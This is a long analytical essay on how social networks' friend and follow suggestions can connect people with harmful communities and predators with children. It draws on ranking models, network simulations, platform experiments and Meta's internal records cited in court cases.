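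Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, made this point at the 2026 trial in which New Mexico accused the company of harming children. He called the product "very good at connecting people with interests" and said it would also do this for someone whose interest was little girls, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In an internal Meta document from 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people recommended to groomers, which suggests that the risk was real.

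Suppose Owen has started looking at posts about stolen card details, and the system can suggest either an old colleague or someone who sells card details. It estimates a 25% chance that Owen and the colleague will become friends and, if they do, 8 interactions between them in the next month, such as messages. For the seller, it estimates a 40% chance and 20 interactions. The colleague scores 0.25 × 8 = 2 and the seller scores 0.40 × 20 = 8, so the seller ranks first. The score counts only interactions between Owen and the person suggested, so it leaves out any effect on the people whose cards Owen might use.

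Now suppose the platform subtracts a penalty for expected harm:

score = chance of acceptance × (expected interaction − λ × expected harm)

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of interactions that the platform treats as equal to one serious harm. If the link with the seller has a 5% chance of leading to a serious fraud, and the link with the colleague has none, the scores change as follows. The last column shows what happens if the platform's detector wrongly puts the seller's risk at 0.1%.

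| λ | Colleague | Seller, risk estimated at 5% | Seller, risk estimated at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.96 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.88 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 7.84 |

With the correct estimate, λ must be more than 300 to put the colleague first. That isn't extreme, since few people would accept a serious fraud in exchange for 300 messages. But moving the seller to second place does little good if Owen's screen has room for ten suggestions. At 400 the seller's score falls to zero, so any candidate with a positive score ranks higher. An eligibility rule works like an unlimited penalty, because no amount of expected interaction can outweigh it.

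With the mistaken estimate, λ would have to exceed 15,000. If the detector also estimated the colleague's risk at 0.1%, a penalty that large would make the colleague's score negative. So the accuracy of the harm estimate matters at least as much as the size of the penalty.

The formula also counts harm only when a suggested link is accepted. But showing a suggestion was enough to harm Flora, because it revealed her real name to her harasser. A platform would need to add a separate term for that kind of harm, not multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

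### Other things the ranking could maximise

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified at the New Mexico trial as an expert on social media algorithms, argued that Meta could use the same algorithms for other purposes. He said that developers set the goals and the algorithm learns from data to meet them better. It was then getting better at showing engaging content, he said, but "It could get better at these integrity goals". He suggested that Meta could optimise for education, give safety and well-being more weight, and ask users more often what they value. It could also rely less on impulsive behaviour and measure value over the long run. He had found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments.

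The court agreed that maximising engagement was not the only way to design such algorithms. Narayanan was describing what Meta could do with its recommendations in general, which is not evidence of how well the alternatives would work for friend suggestions. Companies' published experiments give some idea of how they might turn out.

**Value to both people.** LinkedIn's original system focused on the person viewing the suggestions, so it repeatedly suggested popular members, while inactive members received few invitations. The engineers then required that each inactive member in the scheme receive a minimum expected number of invitations. Their program calculates how much extra weight each of these members needs to reach the minimum and adds it to that member's score.

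One early setting increased invitations to inactive members by as much as 900%, but the acceptance rate for active members' invitations fell by up to 30%. After the engineers weakened the effect, accepted invitations rose by 4.64% among members who visited at least once in six months and by 1.95% among those who visited at least once in three months. Total accepted invitations across all members did not change significantly, and LinkedIn introduced the system for almost everyone.

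This shows that a platform can change its objective for hundreds of millions of people without losing many connections overall. But LinkedIn still measured the recipient's benefit by accepted invitations and return visits, and a fake recruiter who wrote convincing invitations would score well on both measures. The method could be more useful with a different requirement, such as a limit on expected harm. The program would then calculate the penalty needed to stay below that limit, so nobody would have to choose λ by hand.

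**Long-term measures.** The Japanese job-matching service Wantedly Visit used to rank candidates by the chance that a recruiter would contact them multiplied by the chance that they would reply. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested a version that moved up some candidates who had recently received fewer than three recruiter messages, because such users were more likely to leave. The test ran for four weeks with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The odds that a user would leave were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant.

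LinkedIn had also tried adding a retention score to its formula, but saw no improvement in how many inactive members it kept. *Nearline Recommendations for Active Communities @LinkedIn*, QCon's summary of an earlier talk by LinkedIn engineers, describes predicting how a new link would affect members' later activity. These measures cover a longer period than a click, but they still measure only use of the site, and an offender who keeps finding victims has good reason to keep using it. Long-term measures would help more if they included what happens to the victims, for instance whether they close their accounts after meeting someone through a suggestion.

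**Asking users.** A platform could ask people a month later whether they are glad they accepted a suggestion. Their answers may be informative, since *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) used choice experiments in surveys to estimate that users valued Facebook at an average of $101 a month and X at $78, and attributed between 8.1% and 23.7% of platforms' value to direct connections. These averages do not show which connections people regret.

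A survey would reveal the harm in a link with a predator or a fraudster only if the platform asked the right person. Owen and the seller might both give their connection the highest rating, but the owner of a stolen card would never receive the survey. A child who is being groomed may also value the friendship at first and only later understand what the adult was doing.

**An explicit penalty.** In 2019, Instagram already used a formula of this kind for posts. It added the predicted chances of a like and a save, each with its own weight, and subtracted the weighted chance of a negative action such as choosing "See Fewer Posts Like This". For friend suggestions, Zhao and colleagues mention that Snapchat could train its model on cases where users ignored or blocked someone. Training on blocks would probably help with unwanted contact, but not where both people want the link.

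Platforms may have a better source of information than blocks. When Snapchat reused its friend-suggestion embeddings to detect bad actors, two measures of performance improved by 25.9% and 27.1%. Meta checked its Instagram embeddings by training a program to predict an account's topic from the embedding alone. The embeddings used to match people can therefore help identify accounts that a platform should be wary of matching. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether Snapchat's detector affects which friends Snapchat suggests.

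### Labels for harm, and the errors they bring

Narayanan's argument works best for goals that produce plenty of data. A platform learns within seconds whether a user has sent a request, and it can collect billions of such records. Harm may happen months later, in another app or offline, and the victim may never report it. Even when the platform learns of a fraud, it may not know whether the people involved met through a suggestion.

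A model trained on known cases will also tend to find more cases like them. At the New Mexico trial, Nathaniel Lubin, an expert on reducing harm on social media, criticised Meta's public reports on rule-breaking on similar grounds. He said they assessed the company's "own ability to detect problems" and not how common the problems were. A harm term trained on the same detections would miss the problems Meta had not detected. Fraudsters who had learned to avoid the detector would receive almost no penalty, like the seller in the last column of the table.

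False alarms are a problem too, because harmful pairs are rare among the pairs a platform might suggest. Suppose 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among a million pairs, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged pairs are harmful. That may still be acceptable for suggestions, where wrongly flagging a pair does little harm to most people.

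The errors may not be spread evenly, though. Survivors of abuse and people recovering from self-harm use many of the same words as harmful communities, so a detector could cut them off from each other. A platform could reduce this risk by basing the estimate on what users do, such as repeatedly contacting children they don't know, as well as on what they discuss.

Correcting these mistakes is harder than correcting a poor estimate of acceptance. If engineers suspect their model underestimates how often people accept some kinds of friend suggestion, they can show a few more of them and see who accepts, but they can't responsibly suggest suspected predators to children to find out whether the detector was right. Once the penalty stops the platform from suggesting two people to each other, the platform gets little new evidence about that pair, so it has to rely on investigations, reports from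 victims and cases it failed to prevent.

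## How accepted suggestions change a network

When someone accepts a suggestion, the platform gets much more new data about the two accounts than it would if it had kept them apart. Suppose Carla accepts a suggestion to befriend Dev. Her friends are now two steps away from him, so the system can suggest them to him and suggest his friends to her. The acceptance also becomes training data for the ranking model. If Carla and Dev then like the same posts, their embeddings move closer together, and a search that starts from either account will find people who resemble both.

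Some later links form without a suggestion. One of Carla's friends may notice Dev in the comments under her posts and befriend him, which gives the system more candidates to suggest. Through this feedback loop, accepted suggestions affect later ones, including those shown to people who took no part in the first.

### Why rare groups gain the most

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 belongs to a group such as people with a rare illness or people who trade in stolen card details. If a platform picked suggestions at random, a member who looked at 20 new ones every day would see a fellow member once every 500 days on average. If the platform made fellow members 1,000 times more likely to appear, that member would see an average of two a day.

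Football fans can't gain nearly as much. If 1 user in 4 is a fan, 20 random suggestions already include five fans on average, and even a perfect system could only raise that to 20, a fourfold increase. Accurate matching therefore makes the biggest difference to people who would otherwise rarely meet. A factor of 1,000 is plausible. Gregory Waters, one of the researchers who mapped ISIS supporters on Facebook, befriended one supporter and then received dozens of others as suggestions.

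The feedback loop doesn't strengthen every group, though. A simple system might pick one of the user's friends at random and then suggest a random friend of that friend. If the user has 100 friends, 10 of whom belong to a rare group, and half of each member's friends are also members, the system picks a member 10% of the time. Half of those picks lead to another member, so about 5% of suggestions are members. The table shows what happens after 1,000 suggestions, all drawn from the original network.

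| | User accepts 10% of all suggestions | User accepts 30% of members and 10% of others |
|---|---|---|
| New friends in the group | 5 | 15 |
| Other new friends | 95 | 95 |
| Members as a share of all friends, at first 10% | 7.5% | 11.9% |

In the first case the user has more friends in the group than before, but they make up a smaller share of the user's friends, and the next suggestions will include fewer members. In the second case the share grows, and so does the share of members among later suggestions. As a rough rule for a group that accounts for few of the user's friends, the loop strengthens the group's hold if this product is greater than 1:

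share of members' friends who are members × how many times likelier the user is to accept a member than anyone else

In the table, the product is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A slight preference for members is enough if the group is almost closed, but the user needs a strong preference if members' friends are mostly outside the group. The ranking can also change the outcome, because a model trained on the user's acceptances will show members more often than random selection would.

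### Simulations of whole networks

Researchers can't rerun Facebook's history without friend suggestions, so they have used artificial networks to study what suggestions change. Ferrara and colleagues tested five suggestion methods, all of which tended to link accounts that already had a connection in common. Their networks had 1,000 accounts with about 30 links each, and in most of them a minority group made up 30% of the accounts. In every round, each account followed the method's top suggestion and dropped one of its other links at random. After 30 rounds, the method had created about as many links as the network had at the start.

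Four of the five methods, including a version of Twitter's "Who to Follow", also concentrated followers on accounts that were already popular. The fifth, an embedding method called Node2Vec, spread followers more evenly and closed triangles more slowly.

The effect on the minority depended on how strongly each group preferred to link to its own members. When both groups had equally strong preferences, "Who to Follow" and simple friend-of-friend suggestions mainly added links to the majority. When the minority's preference was stronger (0.9 against 0.7, where 0.5 means no preference), the same methods could also increase the share of links within the minority. This fits the rule above, since a group that more strongly prefers its own members gains more from suggestions based on existing links.

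The groups in these networks were fixed, but in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) gave each account an opinion that could change through contact with others. Their networks had 400 accounts and about 5,500 links. They varied how often people in the same community shared an opinion and how separate the communities were. They simulated the networks with and without suggestions, 500 times for each method, and measured how closely each account's opinion matched the average opinion of the accounts it followed.

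Suggestions strengthened echo chambers when most links already joined people of the same opinion but the communities were still well mixed. With Personalized PageRank, a random-walk method, the match between accounts and those they followed rose by 0.02 under one model of how opinions change and by 0.08 under another, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the communities were already almost separate, the changes were −0.01 and zero. In some divided networks, random-walk methods weakened the echo chambers because they could suggest distant accounts from other communities.

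Suggestions can still do harm after a group has closed itself off, because they can bring in recruits. If the members already follow only each other, new links between them can't make their surroundings much more uniform. Cinus and colleagues averaged over the whole network, so a few recruits would barely have affected their results.

The way accounts dropped links affected the results far more than the way they gained them. In the main simulations, an account that accepted a suggestion unfollowed another account at random. When accounts instead tended to unfollow those they disagreed with most, the increases of 0.02 and 0.08 became 0.42 and 0.76. No accounts unfollowed each other in the runs without suggestions, so these larger figures combine the effects of suggestions and unfollowing.

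### Matching by opinion or by shared friends

In April 2026, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, asked what happens when a system mixes the two kinds of matching. In their model, the chance that the system adds a particular link is:

chance of link = ρ × opinion similarity + (1 − ρ) × structural similarity

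Structural similarity depends on the number of shared friends. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how much weight opinions get relative to shared friends, from shared friends only at 0 to opinions only at 1. In each round, every account gains one link chosen this way and drops another at random, and then all accounts adjust their opinions under their neighbours' influence.

Both kinds of matching split the population once the system favoured similar accounts strongly enough. Matching mostly by opinion produced two camps of roughly equal size with no links between them. Matching mostly by shared friends split the network only when that preference was stronger, and it left one large majority and many small communities with opposing views. The network broke into the most pieces when the system matched accounts only by shared friends. This version of the model reproduces one published by Santos, Lelkes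 and Levin in 2021.

Dantas Franco and colleagues measured polarisation as the standard deviation of opinions. It was lower when suggestions were based on shared friends than when they were based on opinions, partly because most people ended up on the same side. But many small, isolated groups may be the worse outcome if the concern is harmful communities.

Suggestions based on both opinion similarity and shared friends did better than suggestions based on only one. When the system matched opinions strongly, adding a weak preference for shared friends kept the network in one piece and made opinions less extreme. Opinions were most moderate when opinion similarity had between about half and three quarters of the weight. Platforms can't simply copy these weights, because the model leaves out every other source of division. With the settings the researchers chose, a connected network always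 reaches agreement if its links stay fixed or change at random.

### Simulated users run by language models

All these models treat opinions as numbers that change according to a formula. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, October 2026) instead used language models to simulate 100 users with about 250 links between them. The simulated users wrote posts about remote work, read each other's posts and gave an updated opinion after each one. In one version, the researchers added 200 suggested links before the discussion began. In a second version, they left the links unchanged and showed each post to four extra users.

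On an opinion scale from −1 to 1, the variance of opinions after 200 posts was 0.64 without suggestions. With suggestions, it was 0.05 to 0.12 higher, depending on the version and on how the researchers chose the extra links or readers. Part of the increase came from users reading more posts. When the researchers stopped each run at the same total number of readings, the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

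The language models also may not have reacted to posts as real people would. After reading a more moderate post from their own side, they moved to a more extreme position in about a fifth of cases. In the version with suggested links, the researchers added all the links at the start and assumed that users accepted every one, so one accepted suggestion could not lead to another. In the other version, one of the two methods for choosing extra readers took users' changing opinions into account, but no new links formed. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how extra links or readers affect a discussion than of how suggestions build a network over time.

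### What the models leave out

Most of these models measure the spread of opinions across a population, and a small dangerous group could form without changing that measure much. If ten people out of 10,000 moved from a neutral opinion to the most extreme one, the variance would rise by only 0.001, a fiftieth of the smallest increase in the main experiment with language models.

Another difficulty is that the networks used by Ferrara, Cinus, Safarpoor Dehkordi and their colleagues were small, with between 100 and 1,000 accounts. If 1 user in 10,000 belonged to a harmful group, most networks of that size would not contain any of its members.

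Opinions are the wrong thing to study in some harmful communities. People can buy and sell stolen card details without agreeing on anything but the price, and an adult can groom a child without changing the child's views on any public question.

The results about links are more useful here than the results about opinions. Suggestions based on shared friends show people other members of their group, whether the group is organized around a political cause or a fraud, and can strengthen an existing preference in either case. A model of harmful communities would need a much larger network containing a rare group. Researchers could then use it to measure how long members take to find each other and how many outsiders join them.

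*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems and polarisation, found the most direct evidence for effects on what people see, weaker evidence for feedback loops, and the weakest evidence for changes in attitudes. Changing what people see may be enough for a fraud ring, because a buyer who is already looking for stolen card details only needs to see the seller.

### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

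In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" with the four weeks after it had reached all users. The number of new links rose by more than a fifth, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. The rise was sudden and Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the new feature was probably the main cause.

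The new links also tied people more closely into their existing networks. The share of new links that closed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%. Most new links closed a triangle even before the launch, so this share had limited room to rise. The median number of triangles that a new link closed rose from five to seven.

Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before, but the increase was largest for the most popular. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained them about 50% faster, compared with roughly 15% for those with fewer than 10,000. Twitter doesn't seem to have favoured popular accounts when choosing suggestions. In data from 2015, it suggested accounts roughly in proportion to how many followers they had, and suggested the most popular slightly less often than that.

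Much of the difference comes from how fast accounts were already growing. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and accounts with a few hundred grew by about 0.3%. If suggestions added 0.05% to every account's followers each day, the largest accounts would grow 50% faster and the smaller ones only 17% faster. Users also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion.

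Suggesting popular accounts could help or hinder harmful communities. A well-known propagandist would gain followers faster, and each new follower would give the system another route to the people around the propagandist. But most very popular accounts belong to celebrities or news outlets, which lead suggestions out of a closed cluster.

### Experiments on Twitter, IBM and LinkedIn

*An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) later tested how far Twitter's suggestions could shape a new user's network. It started with 4.2 million people who joined in 2016. For about 500,000 of them, Twitter had enough accounts to suggest from at least three separate clusters (sets of accounts with many followers in common). The researchers randomly divided these users into four groups. One group saw 20 accounts from a single cluster at the top of their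 suggestions, another saw accounts from two clusters and a third saw accounts from three. The fourth got Twitter's usual suggestions.

About 2% of these users, or roughly 10,000 people, followed exactly the 20 accounts at the top of the list, many of them with a "follow all" button. Among these 10,000, the accounts followed by the single-cluster group were 64% more similar to each other than those followed by the three-cluster group, and a gap remained as their networks grew. For people who chose 30 accounts, the suggestions made little difference to how varied their networks were, because they had also followed accounts from elsewhere.

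Suggestions therefore had the strongest effect on people who relied on them completely. If a new user's 20 suggestions all came from one extremist cluster and the user pressed "follow all", their Twitter network would begin inside that cluster. Few users relied on suggestions this completely, but 2% of millions of new users is still a lot of people.

The experiment also showed that groups randomly assigned different suggestions stayed on Twitter at about the same rate. Among new users in general, those with more varied networks were more likely to be active three months later, apparently because people who build such networks differ in other ways that make them more likely to stay.

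People also don't always use the links they form by accepting suggestions. An earlier experiment on SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network, gave groups of about 600 employees suggestions from different algorithms. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that employees accepted friend-of-friend suggestions most often but were least active on the resulting links. It also reports that the suggestions reduced homophily between groups of employees, so suggestions do not always push similar people together.

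LinkedIn's experiments on People You May Know were much larger, and found that acquaintances help people change jobs. The company randomly assigned more than 4 million members to different versions of the ranking in 2015, and over 16 million in 2019. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, and others fewer. The researchers then used the 2015 experiment to check whether members moved to companies where their new connections already worked, because the 2019 one was too recent to follow people into new jobs.

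The chance of such a move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, and then fell. Connections who rarely messaged each other also helped more than those who messaged often. A simple comparison of the same data, without the random variation, had made close ties look more useful than weak ones, so a company that relied on it would have changed its suggestions in the wrong direction.

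Neither the Twitter experiment nor the LinkedIn ones measured fraud, abuse or extremism. Platforms would need to run different experiments to find out how many people end up in harmful communities because of suggestions.

### What would have happened without the suggestion

A platform's count of people who joined a group by accepting a suggestion includes some who would have joined anyway, just as LinkedIn's figures for connections included some that would have formed without a suggestion.

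Suppose a platform turns off group suggestions for 100,000 randomly chosen users and leaves them on for another 100,000. Among the users with suggestions, 250 join extremist groups, 160 of them (64%) by accepting a suggestion. Among the users without suggestions, 180 join by other routes. The suggestions therefore added only 70 joins, or 28% of the 250, and about 90 of the 160 people who accepted a suggestion would have joined anyway.

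The numbers are invented, but the problem affects a well-known real figure. Facebook found internally that its recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups, but the share of joins the tools added could be much smaller. Counting accepted suggestions can also miss part of the effect, as Su and colleagues point out in their study of Twitter's 2010 launch of follow suggestions. Someone may ignore a suggested account and look it up a week later, which the platform will record as a search.

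Randomly withholding suggestions solves most of this problem, but users affect each other. If someone with suggestions joins an extremist group and invites a friend whose suggestions are off, the friend's join is counted among users without suggestions. The experiment then understates the effect of suggestions. LinkedIn's researchers checked for a similar problem by comparing the number of connection requests received by members assigned to different versions of the ranking, and found no difference.

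Zhang and colleagues used simulations to find out how large such errors might be. Their network began with 100 accounts and gained five at every step. Each new account first linked to some strangers and then to some friends of friends. For part of the time, all accounts also received suggestions and accepted half of them. The researchers ran the simulation again without suggestions to learn the true effect, which they could then compare with estimates from ordinary evaluation methods.

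A before-and-after comparison overestimated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering, making it about twice its true size, because clustering would have changed over the same period anyway. For embedding-based suggestions, the comparison got the direction of the effect wrong, because clustering fell during the simulation but would have fallen further without the suggestions. Even after a correction for users' effects on each other, randomised tests overestimated the effect of embedding-based suggestions on homophily and underestimated that of friend-of-friend suggestions.

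The suggestions continued to affect the network after they were switched off. Newcomers still met people through links that the suggestions had created, and some of these later friendships would not have formed otherwise. The delayed effects could also differ from the immediate ones. Friend-of-friend suggestions made the number of links per account more equal while they were on, but after they stopped, the numbers became considerably less equal than they would have been without the suggestions.

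A platform that stops suggesting extremist groups may see little change in the following month, even if its suggestions had been important, because existing members, including those who first arrived through a suggestion, keep inviting their friends. The platform would learn more by leaving a random selection of new groups out of its suggestions from the day they are created, before anyone knows which will turn out to be harmful. A year later, it could compare how many harmful groups had grown large among those it left out and among the rest. This would still miss people who could not find one group and joined another instead.

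## Suggestions that connected adults with children

Contact between adults and children is the best-documented harm from link suggestions, because lawsuits have made some of Meta's internal records public. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented a 2019 Meta report at the trial of its antitrust case against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025). New Mexico's First Judicial District Court quoted other records in its 2026 findings. School districts suing several social media companies quoted more in their court filing, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Norring (2026), a campaigner whose son died of fentanyl poisoning, attached a packet of excerpts to her testimony before a US Senate subcommittee.

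The school districts and Norring selected passages that support their side. The New Mexico judge also heard Meta's witnesses, so the court's findings carry more weight where the sources address the same points.

### How following children leads to more children

When an adult follows several children on Instagram, the system treats this like any other interest and looks for similar accounts. Meta tested this in June 2019 and found that "Users that follow minors' accounts will be recommended similar accounts", along with photos of teenagers in the Explore tab, according to the New Mexico court. In another test that year, Instagram suggested a minor first to an account that was behaving like a groomer's. Meta explained that "The recommendation algorithms worked as intended", as quoted in Norring's packet.

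In June 2020 Meta set up a test account and used it to follow accounts that sexualised minors. Instagram then recommended more like them. Meta had to report the top result in Explore to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

Suggestions based on shared friends or similar embeddings can connect adults with children. When an adult befriends a child, the child's classmates become the adult's friends of friends. An embedding search can also find children who share no friends with the adult. Both methods can do this without information about anyone's age or the adult's intentions.

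According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, New Mexico's complaint alleges that People You May Know suggested children whose accounts matched terms that adults had searched for.

A rough calculation shows how shared friends alone could increase the share of minors among an adult's suggestions. Suppose a system suggests random friends of friends, 80% of minors' friends are minors, and 5% of adults' friends are minors. If 3% of an adult's own friends are minors, then 7.25% of that adult's suggestions will be minors (0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.05). If 30% of the adult's friends are minors, the share rises to 27.5% (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05).

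These inputs are invented, and were chosen to give results close to what Meta found on Instagram in 2019, when minors made up 7% of follow suggestions to all adults and 27% of those to groomers. Other inputs would fit just as well, but the example shows that accounts' existing connections can produce a gap of this size without any fault in the code.

### What Meta's figures count

Besides the written records, the New Mexico jury heard from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports that he described an internal document about accounts known for inappropriate interactions with children. The table lists the main figures.

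| Figure | What it measures | Platform and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | Minors as a share of follow suggestions to groomers | Instagram, 2019 | Internal report, in Bloomberg Law |
| 7% | Minors as a share of follow suggestions to all adults | Instagram, 2019 | Internal report, in Bloomberg Law |
| Nearly 2 million | Minors suggested to groomers in three months | Instagram, 2019 | Internal report, in Bloomberg Law and Norring |
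| 22% | Share of those suggestions that led to a follow request | Instagram, 2019 | Internal document, in Norring |
| 1.4 million | Potentially violating accounts suggested to teenagers in one day | Instagram, 2022 | Internal audit, cited in the school districts' brief |
| 80% | Share of violating adult-minor connections that an employee attributed to People You May Know | Facebook, October 2020 | Internal chat, quoted by the New Mexico court |
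| 31% | Minors as a share of the friends of about 8 million accounts known for inappropriate interactions with children | Not reported | Testimony, in Hughes |

The New Mexico court gives 26% where Bloomberg Law and Norring give 27%. These may be different counts. The court's quotation refers to the share of "people" recommended to groomers who were teenagers, while Norring's packet refers to "follow recommendations" and minors. If Instagram suggested the same child to 50 groomers, that would be one person but 50 suggestions. The 27% is the better figure to compare with the 7%, because both are shares of follow suggestions. The ratio is 3.9, which Meta's document rounds to "nearly 4x". With 26% it would be 3.7.

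Some of the suggestions counted in the 7% may have been harmless, since a 19-year-old may still have school friends who are 17, and aunts follow their nieces. But "all adults" also includes groomers whom Meta had not identified.

The difference between 27% and 7% also depends on how Meta identified groomers. If Meta labelled accounts as groomers partly because they followed many children, the definition would explain some of the difference. The ratio would then be weaker evidence about groomers in general, but it would still show that Instagram was suggesting children to accounts that Meta could identify. The quoted passages don't make clear whether Meta labelled these accounts before Instagram made the suggestions or only later, for the analysis.

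Meta also had poor information about age. Instagram did not ask new users for a date of birth until December 2019, according to the school districts' brief, and in April 2020 an employee wrote that the company had ages for only about 55% of people. According to another internal document, at least 30% to 40% of teenagers were registered as adults. If Meta relied on registered ages, it missed many minors in both the 27% and the 7%, so the true numbers were higher.

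The figures of nearly 2 million minors and 22% are much more likely to date from 2019 than from 2023, the year given in the school districts' brief and repeated in an advocacy essay, After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*. Bloomberg Law reports the 2 million as one of the 2019 findings, and in Norring's packet the figure appears in the same sentence as "nearly 4x", the ratio between the 2019 percentages. The brief's date may come from a later document that repeated the old numbers.

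The date matters because Meta says it introduced technology in 2021 to stop such suggestions. If Instagram had suggested 2 million minors to groomers in three months of 2023, that technology would have failed badly. But the figure is from 2019, so it can't show whether the technology worked.

Norring's packet multiplies 2 million by 22% and concludes that roughly 440,000 children received follow requests from groomers. But the 22% is a share of suggestions, and Instagram may have suggested each child to several groomers. If it suggested each child to three groomers on average, it made 6 million suggestions, and 22% of those is 1.32 million follow requests. Some children may have received many requests and others none. So 440,000 is close to the lowest possible number of requests, but the number of children who received one could be higher or lower.

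The 22% may also leave out some contact. Instagram users send a follow request only to a private account, because they can follow a public one immediately. If Meta used "follow request" in this strict sense, the figure does not include adults who followed a child's public account.

The 2022 audit's figure of 1.4 million counts the potentially violating adult accounts that Instagram suggested to teenagers, and one such account could be suggested to many teenagers on the same day. "Potential" violators may also be a much broader category than groomers. The brief gives no total for 2022, but it cites a 2019 estimate that 3.5 million profiles were having inappropriate interactions with children through Instagram's direct messages. The 1.4 million equals 40% of that estimate, though Meta may have defined the two groups differently.

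The 80% figure for People You May Know comes from an October 2020 chat message, which the court, the school districts and Norring all quote in the same words. beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram's algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment* gives a competing figure of 75%. It reposts an Engadget article about a Wall Street Journal report, which attributed the figure to one employee. The 75% describes inappropriate "contact" and the 80% describes "connections", so both could be correct. The 80% is safer to cite because its original wording is public, but it is still one employee's statement, without the analysis behind it.

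Neither percentage measures how many connections the feature added, because some of these adults would have found the same children anyway. But an adult searching by name has to know the name first, while People You May Know could show him the names and photos of children he had never heard of. It may therefore have added more connections between these adults and children than it does between classmates.

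The 80% and 75% figures are also about Facebook's feature, while the 2019 and 2022 figures are about Instagram's "Accounts You May Follow", so the 80% does not apply to the 2 million.

According to Hughes, Levine testified that about 31% of the friends of the 8 million accounts were minors, and that the accounts had found them through the recommendation algorithm. Accounts normally find some friends in other ways, so the claim in the document may have been narrower. If the 31% covers all friends, it is close to the 30% in the calculation above, and ordinary friend-of-friend suggestions would keep recommending large numbers of children to these accounts.

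### From a suggestion to abuse

In August 2018 Guy Rosen, now Meta's chief information security officer, described to Adam Mosseri how strangers reach girls on the company's platforms. Someone looks up a girl because of her appearance, sends her a message or a friend request, and they start messaging. "That is where all the bad stuff happens", Rosen wrote, according to the school districts' brief. A suggestion can replace the search, so the stranger no longer has to look for anyone.

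Meta's figures cover this sequence only up to the follow request. They do not include how many children accepted, how many of those children then received sexual messages, or how many adults went on to abuse a child. A child who refuses a request has still come to an offender's attention, but the harm is likely to be much smaller.

Other figures count harassment without recording how the people met, so they include cases such as strangers commenting on a public post. Meta employees estimated that 100,000 children a day experienced harassment, according to beSpacific. Another employee put the number of victims at 500,000 a day in English-speaking markets alone, according to Norring's packet.

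An After Babel essay cites US federal sex-trafficking cases from 2019 to 2023. The place of recruitment was known for 949 victims, and traffickers had recruited 215 of them on Facebook or Instagram. The essay uses such figures to estimate that traffickers recruit at least 100,000 minors a year on Meta's platforms. The estimate assumes that US trafficking that does not reach federal court resembles the cases that do, and it does not separate recruitment that began with a suggestion from recruitment that began with a message or an advertisement.

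### What Meta knew and how it answered

According to the CNN report, New Mexico's complaint alleges that Facebook employees warned senior executives as early as 2018 that the platform was helping predators reach children, and that executives rejected the fixes they proposed. By 2021 an internal document had identified People You May Know (PYMK) as a main link between children and predators. Executives reportedly rejected advice to stop the feature from recommending adults to minors. One employee asked how the company had not "just turned off PYMK between adults and children".

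An internal Meta document from July 2020 discussed why Instagram lacked some of Facebook's protections for children. At the time, Meta had not wanted to block parents and older relatives on Facebook from contacting younger ones, according to Ortutay (2024), in *Meta’s ‘historical reluctance’ to protect children on Instagram laid bare*. The document's author called this reasoning "less than compelling" and said that Meta had sacrificed children's safety for a "big growth bet".

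The concern about relatives is partly justified for a rule that would bar every adult from every child's suggestions. A grandmother might take longer to find her grandson, but she could search for his name or ask his parents for help. The concern barely applies to a narrower rule covering only adults whom Meta already suspected, since it would affect few grandmothers.

Meta's staff also had limited time for the problem. Instagram's safety team planned no "major proactive work" on several kinds of harm, including some forms of child exploitation, in the first half of 2019, according to a planning document cited by Bloomberg Law. In July 2020 an employee asked what the company was doing about grooming. A colleague replied, "Somewhere between zero and negligible", and added that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half".

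At the FTC trial, Rosen said it would be unfair to claim that Meta had starved Instagram's safety team. He said these problems existed across the industry and that no other company had invested as much in addressing them. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can spend more than its competitors and still spend too little. However, a chat between two employees is also weak evidence of what the whole company was doing.

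Meta has repeatedly objected to how its opponents use these records. It called the FTC's evidence "out-of-context and years-old documents", told Ortutay that New Mexico relied on "cherry-picked documents", and wrote in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that lawyers had "selectively cited" its records. In August 2026 it settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*.

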